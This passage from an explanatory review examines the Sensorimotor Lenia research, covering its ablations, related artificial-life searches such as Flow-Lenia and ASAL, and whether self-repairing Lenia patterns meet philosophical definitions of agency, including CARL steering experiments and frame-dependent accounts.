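The preprint's description of the test lists strengths for this noise from 0.5 to 4.5, but its results table lists 0.2 to 1.8. The table is almost certainly right, because its results for strength 1.0 are identical to those of a separate test that gave every cell noise of strength 1. The two tests are the same at that strength, so their results should match. The list in the description matches the strengths for noise in the starting patch, so it may have been copied from there by mistake.

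### Removing parts of the method

Hamon and colleagues also ran ablations, versions of the search with one component removed or replaced.

Without obstacles in training, the search produced patterns that were faster on an open grid but much less robust, especially against moving obstacles. Speed alone might make a pattern robust, so the authors compared patterns of similar speed from the two versions. Those trained with obstacles were still more robust. This is the most convincing ablation because it separates the effect of obstacles from that of distant goals, and because the version without obstacles selected its own starts.

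The second ablation replaced gradient descent with random mutation. Instead of taking 125 gradient steps, it made 125 mutated copies of the same parent and kept the one with the lowest loss. Most of the resulting patterns exploded or vanished. This shows that gradient descent beats this kind of mutation on a small budget, but the mutation method is a weak comparison. Its 125 copies amount to a single generation of evolution, while gradient steps build on one another, and each mutation alters every bump in all ten kernels at once. A stronger evolutionary algorithm, with smaller mutations over many generations, might narrow the gap.

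The third ablation replaced the curriculum with goals drawn uniformly from the whole grid. The search missed most of the distant goals and reached only a small part of the grid. It found 110 moving solitons, compared with 486 for the full method and 30 for random search. Hamon and colleagues expect that uniform goals would give similar results with enough computation, because a search makes progress only on goals within reach, so a curriculum emerges on its own.

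The last two ablations began from the 40 starts per run that had passed the full method's check on the first three goals, so both benefited from the components they were meant to remove. The experiment may therefore understate the value of the curriculum, since a search with uniform goals from the beginning might have found fewer than 110 moving solitons. It could either understate or overstate the value of the gradient, because the starts were better than average but the program had chosen them for how well they suited gradient descent.

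The journal paper concludes that curriculum, diversity search and gradient descent are all key, but none of the ablations isolates diversity. A test of diversity alone would keep the gradient descent and the curriculum but always set the next goal further along one straight line. The evidence that varied goals help comes from a single run, in which the ancestry of the best pattern followed a winding path.

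### Other automated searches of Lenia

Later searches of Lenia optimise for different things, so their yields are not comparable with those of Sensorimotor Lenia. Leniabreeder, Faldor and Cully's evolutionary system, keeps the best pattern found so far in each niche. A niche can be a combination of properties that the user defines, such as a certain mass and speed, or a region of a feature space that the program learns from the patterns. The aim is to fill as many niches as possible, whereas the Sensorimotor Lenia search looks for patterns that reach target positions on a grid.

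*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ASAL, a system that scores images of a simulation using CLIP, a large neural network pretrained on internet data to match pictures with text. ASAL can search for a simulation whose images fit a written prompt, one that keeps producing images unlike its earlier ones, or a set of simulations that differ as much as possible from one another. *Sensorimotor Lenia* needed a hand-made target disk and a loss specific to moving patterns, whereas ASAL also works on other simulated worlds, including the Game of Life and flocks of bird-like objects. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second model that proposes new prompts during the search.

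This generality is a drawback when looking for robust patterns. An image of an undisturbed pattern does not show whether the pattern would survive a collision, and none of ASAL's three scores rewards recovery from damage. In the ablation without obstacles, training for speed alone produced fast patterns that broke easily, which suggests that a search must include disturbances to find patterns that withstand them.

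## Whether the patterns are agents

In the journal paper, Hamon and colleagues propose that their patterns have "a primitive form of sensorimotor agency". In tests, many patterns kept their form and moved among obstacles. Whether that amounts to agency depends on the definition of an agent, which differs among biologists, philosophers and computer scientists.

### Three conditions for a sensorimotor agent

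Hamon and colleagues define a sensorimotor agent as a system that forms its own body, maintains itself as an individual, and behaves functionally in its environment. In Lenia, this means a pattern must form a stable soliton, withstand damage from obstacles, and travel through a field of them.

They take the term from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who used it for agency rooted in self-sustaining networks of sensorimotor schemes. A scheme is roughly a coordination of sensing and movement, such as reaching for a cup. In Di Paolo's account, these networks have their own norms for skilful and coherent action as well as survival. The obstacle test is narrower because it scores only survival.

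The conditions about forming and maintaining a body come from autopoiesis, a concept introduced by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system produces and maintains itself by creating its own parts. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane that holds those reactions together. The grid cells in Lenia are permanent, but a moving soliton keeps producing new mass in front while old mass decays behind it. On the accounts that Hamon and colleagues follow, an autopoietic system must also regulate its interactions with its surroundings to count as an agent.

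Hamon and colleagues contrast the enactive view of cognition with a mechanistic view. In mechanistic research, which includes most work on robots, engineers supply a body, sensors and motors, and then train a controller to use them. Enactive research begins with simple elements and local laws, and a body has to form before anything can sense or act. Mechanistic methods have produced skilled machines. The bodies that form in enactive models break easily, and in the preprint Hamon and colleagues suggest that this is a major reason why few AI researchers have adopted the enactive approach. Their project uses machine learning, which researchers have mostly applied to ready-made bodies, to study how a body forms.

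The robustness score comes from the same tradition. Maturana and Varela introduced the idea of a system's cognitive domain, and Beer (2014) worked it out for a simple case in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*. Beer divides the possible disturbances of a glider into those that destroy it and those that do not, then maps the cognitive domain from the glider's reaction to each disturbance it survives. The disturbances can be listed because each cell in the Game of Life is either alive or dead. For instance, the 16 cells around a 3 × 3 block have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible arrangements.

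Lenia's continuous states and wide kernels make it impossible to list every disturbance, so the robustness score is based on a sample of obstacle layouts. The score depends on which layouts are sampled, as the high death rates with fast-moving obstacles show. The score also leaves out the reactions that Beer mapped.

### How the wording changed

The preprint used "agent" more loosely, for any pattern that held together as one body, even if it stayed in place. The journal paper calls such a pattern only a stable soliton. The preprint's definition of "sensorimotor agent" was already nearly the same as the journal paper's, so the totals did not change.

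The journal paper also adds a discussion of competing definitions of agency and suggests that agency may be a matter of degree. Its methods section still uses the old wording, "empirical agency test".

### Damage, collisions and steering

Hamon and colleagues removed part of a pattern by hand, on a grid without obstacles, to see how it would respond to an obstacle. The pattern grew back and changed direction. They describe this as morphological computation, meaning that changes in a body's form perform functions usually attributed to a brain. The pattern has no separate sensor or controller, and the local rule is enough to explain a turn. Losing mass on one side alters growth and decay in the cells nearby. If the pattern survives, these changes restore its usual lopsided shape, which may now point in another direction, and the pattern then moves that way.

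Apart from small effects of the square grid, a pattern is equally stable at any angle, so nothing returns it to its old heading after an obstacle turns it. If the new heading still leads into the obstacle, the pattern loses more mass and may turn again. It could therefore appear to avoid the obstacle even if each turn were random. Measuring how patterns turn after equal cuts on different sides would show whether they reliably turn away from damage, but the published observation is only qualitative.

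The team also placed several copies of one starting patch on a larger grid, all under the same rule. Many of the resulting patterns collided without merging or destroying each other. Hamon and colleagues suspect that this is a by-product of training, which penalised excess growth and so may have favoured rules that suppress any extra mass nearby, including mass from another pattern. Under some rules, two patterns attracted each other and travelled together, separated briefly at an obstacle, and then rejoined. Under others, a collision produced a third pattern that also travelled among obstacles. This seemed to happen when one of the two had just hit a wall. Hamon and colleagues think that its regrowth after the impact, together with mass from the other pattern, provided enough material for a new one.

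In another experiment, the team added a substance that attracts a pattern, so that a person could lead the pattern around by moving a disk of it. The attraction came from a rule added for the experiment, which the team found by random search, with a person making the final selection. The pattern returned to its normal behaviour once the disk was gone, but the added rule also upset the balance of growth and decay, and sometimes the pattern died, exploded or reproduced.

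The search ran only one pattern at a time, so it did not select for any of these interactions. However, Hamon and colleagues observed the interactions in selected patterns and give no rates for them. They tentatively call the interactions a primitive form of communication, which goes well beyond this evidence.

### Survival without progress

The obstacle test doesn't require a pattern to keep moving, so a pattern can be labelled a "sensorimotor agent" without showing functional behaviour, one of the three conditions.

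The team measured the patterns' speeds among obstacles, and the fastest patterns clearly keep moving. The best ones also got past hand-drawn walls, corners and dead ends. This answers the objection for those patterns, but not for all 261 that passed. A minimum speed among obstacles would be easy to add to the definition.

### Whose goals the patterns serve

The researchers chose the target positions, the loss and the obstacles. This is a problem under the definition in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which requires an agent's norms to be its own. The definition has three conditions: the system defines itself as an individual, it actively modulates its exchanges with the environment, and it does so according to norms that arise from its own organisation. The paper applies them to five cases:

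| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium steering by chemical signals, dependent on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

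The best argument for counting the Lenia patterns as agents is that the designers' goals applied only during the search. A finished pattern runs without a target or a loss, and it disappears if its growth and decay fall out of balance. Barandiaran and colleagues trace the norms of living things to this kind of precariousness, because some processes must happen for the system to continue. They also allow that an agent's origin can depend heavily on other agents. Similarly, organisms' needs are their own even though natural selection shaped them.

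This defence works for self-repair but less well for movement, which the designers required. A bacterium needs matter and energy from outside, so swimming can help it survive. A Lenia pattern gains mass wherever the weighted sums are right, without taking in matter or energy, and no part of the grid has anything it needs that another part lacks.

Moreno (2018), in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, argues that understanding and building minimal agents ultimately requires studying how biology produced them, and emphasises the material conditions for agency. By that standard, calling a Lenia pattern an agent would require explaining what it is made from and how it keeps itself supplied. Ordinary Lenia has no such explanation, because its rule creates and deletes mass freely.

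A later version of Lenia removes this freedom. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2022), in *Flow-Lenia*, introduced a rule that moves matter around without creating or destroying it. The kernels and growth functions work as before, but their output, U, now determines where matter flows. With a single channel, the velocity of the flow is

F = (1 − α)∇U − α∇A,

where A is the amount of matter in a cell and ∇ gives the direction and steepness of the increase. The value of α rises from 0 to 1 as a cell fills up. Matter in sparse areas therefore moves towards higher U, while matter in crowded areas spreads out.

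In the journal version of *Flow-Lenia*, Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) ran the same 105 random rules in Flow-Lenia and ordinary Lenia. Flow-Lenia produced mostly compact patterns, while ordinary Lenia produced mostly empty grids or explosions. A simple evolutionary search also found a Flow-Lenia pattern that could get through obstacles. They caution that this result is hard to compare with Sensorimotor Lenia, because matter in Flow-Lenia is conserved and cannot vanish. For the same reason, survival in Flow-Lenia is weaker evidence that a pattern maintains itself.

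Flow-Lenia is more relevant to agency when several species compete. Matter can carry its own rule settings, here the kernel strengths. When matter with different settings flows into the same cell, the cell takes one set at random, with larger inflows more likely to be chosen, so one species can convert another's matter. Plantec and colleagues ran such worlds for 500,000 steps with random mutations and saw some species displace others. The number of species grew more slowly than the mutation rate, which they take as a sign of competition. However, they count any difference in settings as a new species, even if it has no visible effect.

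In one variant, matter decays at a fixed rate, and patterns must replace it by converting food or other patterns' matter. Movement can then help a pattern maintain itself, which it does not do in Sensorimotor Lenia. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2025) has since extended automated search from single patterns to the dynamics of whole Flow-Lenia ecosystems.

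### Action or mere stability

A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a push, but it is not usually considered an agent. A Lenia pattern's recovery after meeting an obstacle could be the same kind of stability, with its change of direction as a side effect. The pattern also does not seem to be the active source of the interaction, since obstacles change it but it cannot change them.

The point about influence has a reasonable answer, because Barandiaran and colleagues do not require an agent to overpower its environment. Their example is a gliding bird, which lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements. Similarly, a Lenia pattern that turns changes which obstacles it will meet next. The obstacle only deletes mass, and the new heading comes from how the remaining mass reorganises. This makes the turn more active than passive osmosis. To count as regulation, though, the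 turn must also serve the pattern's survival. That depends on whether patterns reliably turn away from damage, which has not been measured.

Newer work suggests that turning alone is weak evidence that a pattern is an agent. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) built a system called CARL that intervenes in Lenia while it runs. CARL uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. At each step, it observes the last four states of the grid and can add or remove a little mass within a small disk, or do nothing.

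In the first task, CARL had to keep the total mass near a target for 150 steps, under 85 different rules. The reward at each step was

r = −√(|M − τ|/N) − c (if CARL acts),

where M is the total mass, τ the target, N the number of cells and c the cost of an action. The reward does not mention solitons. But when actions are costly, the cheapest way to hold the mass steady is to create a pattern that maintains itself. CARL did so more often, and under more rules, than several simple hand-written strategies. To check the results, Cvjetko and colleagues let each final grid run for another 5,000 steps without intervention.

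They then trained a second version of CARL to steer 48 of the solitons the first had created. They scored how closely a soliton's movement matched the desired direction, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for movement at right angles. The average was 0.91 both for the solitons and directions used in training and for new solitons. It fell to 0.81 for new directions and 0.76 when both were new. CARL learned to make a brief change and then stop, after which the soliton continued in its new direction.

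Nobody had selected these solitons for surviving obstacles, yet a small change in mass could permanently change their direction. So the patterns that Hamon and colleagues call agents are not unique in turning permanently after a disturbance. They are distinctive because they recover from repeated and much larger losses without help. CARL's solitons sometimes disintegrated or exploded when they hit walls, and CARL generally could not restore a disrupted one.

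### Where the agency lies

Cvjetko and colleagues also let people guide solitons through mazes by giving CARL a direction and changing it along the way. The person chose the route, CARL turned the directions into small changes of mass, and the soliton kept its form and heading between those changes. CARL observed only the mass on the grid, not the maze itself. Someone who saw only a recording of the grid might credit the soliton with finding its own way out.

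Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, offer a way to describe such cases. They argue that one can judge a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices about four things. Applied to Lenia, the choices are:

- **Boundary.** One can count only the soliton's mass, include the nearby cells that its kernels reach, or include CARL as well.
- **Source of action.** A description in terms of single cells contains only the local rule. A description in terms of shape and heading can treat the pattern as a cause of its own movement.
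- **Goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. Even a rock can have the "goal" of rolling downhill, so one needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptation.** A change of heading can count as adaptation, or as the fixed output of a rule that never changes.

A robust soliton can reasonably be called a minimal agent if we draw the agent's boundary around it and take survival as its goal. If the goal is instead to leave the maze, the system pursuing it includes CARL and the person.

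*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It instead sorts systems into three ordered classes of information processing and allows agency only in the highest. But frame-dependence still allows objective results. Once researchers have fixed the boundary and the test, anyone can check whether a pattern passes, although the choice of frame remains open to dispute.

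### Measures that would work outside Lenia

Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are specific to their system and call for more general measures. The idea behind the robustness score is general, though, because researchers can test any system to see which disturbances it survives. Only the choice of disturbances is specific to Lenia. But a high score isn't evidence that a pattern has beliefs or goals, which some definitions of an agent require.

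*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives one such definition. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state of the world is hidden, observations give clues to it, and actions earn rewards. Biehl and Virgo call a system an agent if one can consistently interpret it as solving such a problem. The interpretation assigns each internal state of the system a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. When the system receives an input, its next internal state must correspond to the belief Bayes' theorem gives. Its outputs must also be the best actions given its beliefs and its reward.

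For a Lenia pattern, the internal state could be the arrangement of its mass, the input the damage it receives, and the output its movement. A lopsided dent might then represent a belief that there is an obstacle on the left. Researchers would have to show that successive dents follow Bayes' theorem exactly, because the definition does not cover approximate updating. They would also need a reward that rules out some behaviour, since, as Abel and colleagues note, a reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any behaviour. The definition also takes the system's boundary as given, whereas in Lenia finding the boundary is part of the problem. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) develops a related approach that considers only externally observable behaviour. For Lenia, this approach would use a pattern's path among the obstacles and ignore the arrangement of its mass.

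Hamon and colleagues suggest that this kind of work could be useful for AI. Large language models now act on the web, which makes it harder to separate the AI from its environment of users and websites. The team argues that researchers need ways to measure emergent agency in such systems, and that worlds like Lenia could inform the debate because they are rich enough for agent-like behaviour and simple enough to study. They make this suggestion briefly at the end of the paper, with no experiment to support it, and surviving disk-shaped obstacles on a grid has no obvious counterpart in a language model.

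Lenia could plausibly be used to test proposed measures of agency. Researchers know its complete rule and can replay any collision with one detail changed. They could check whether a measure gives a robust moving soliton a higher score than a stationary one, and whether the score for a soliton in a maze changes when they include CARL in the system.
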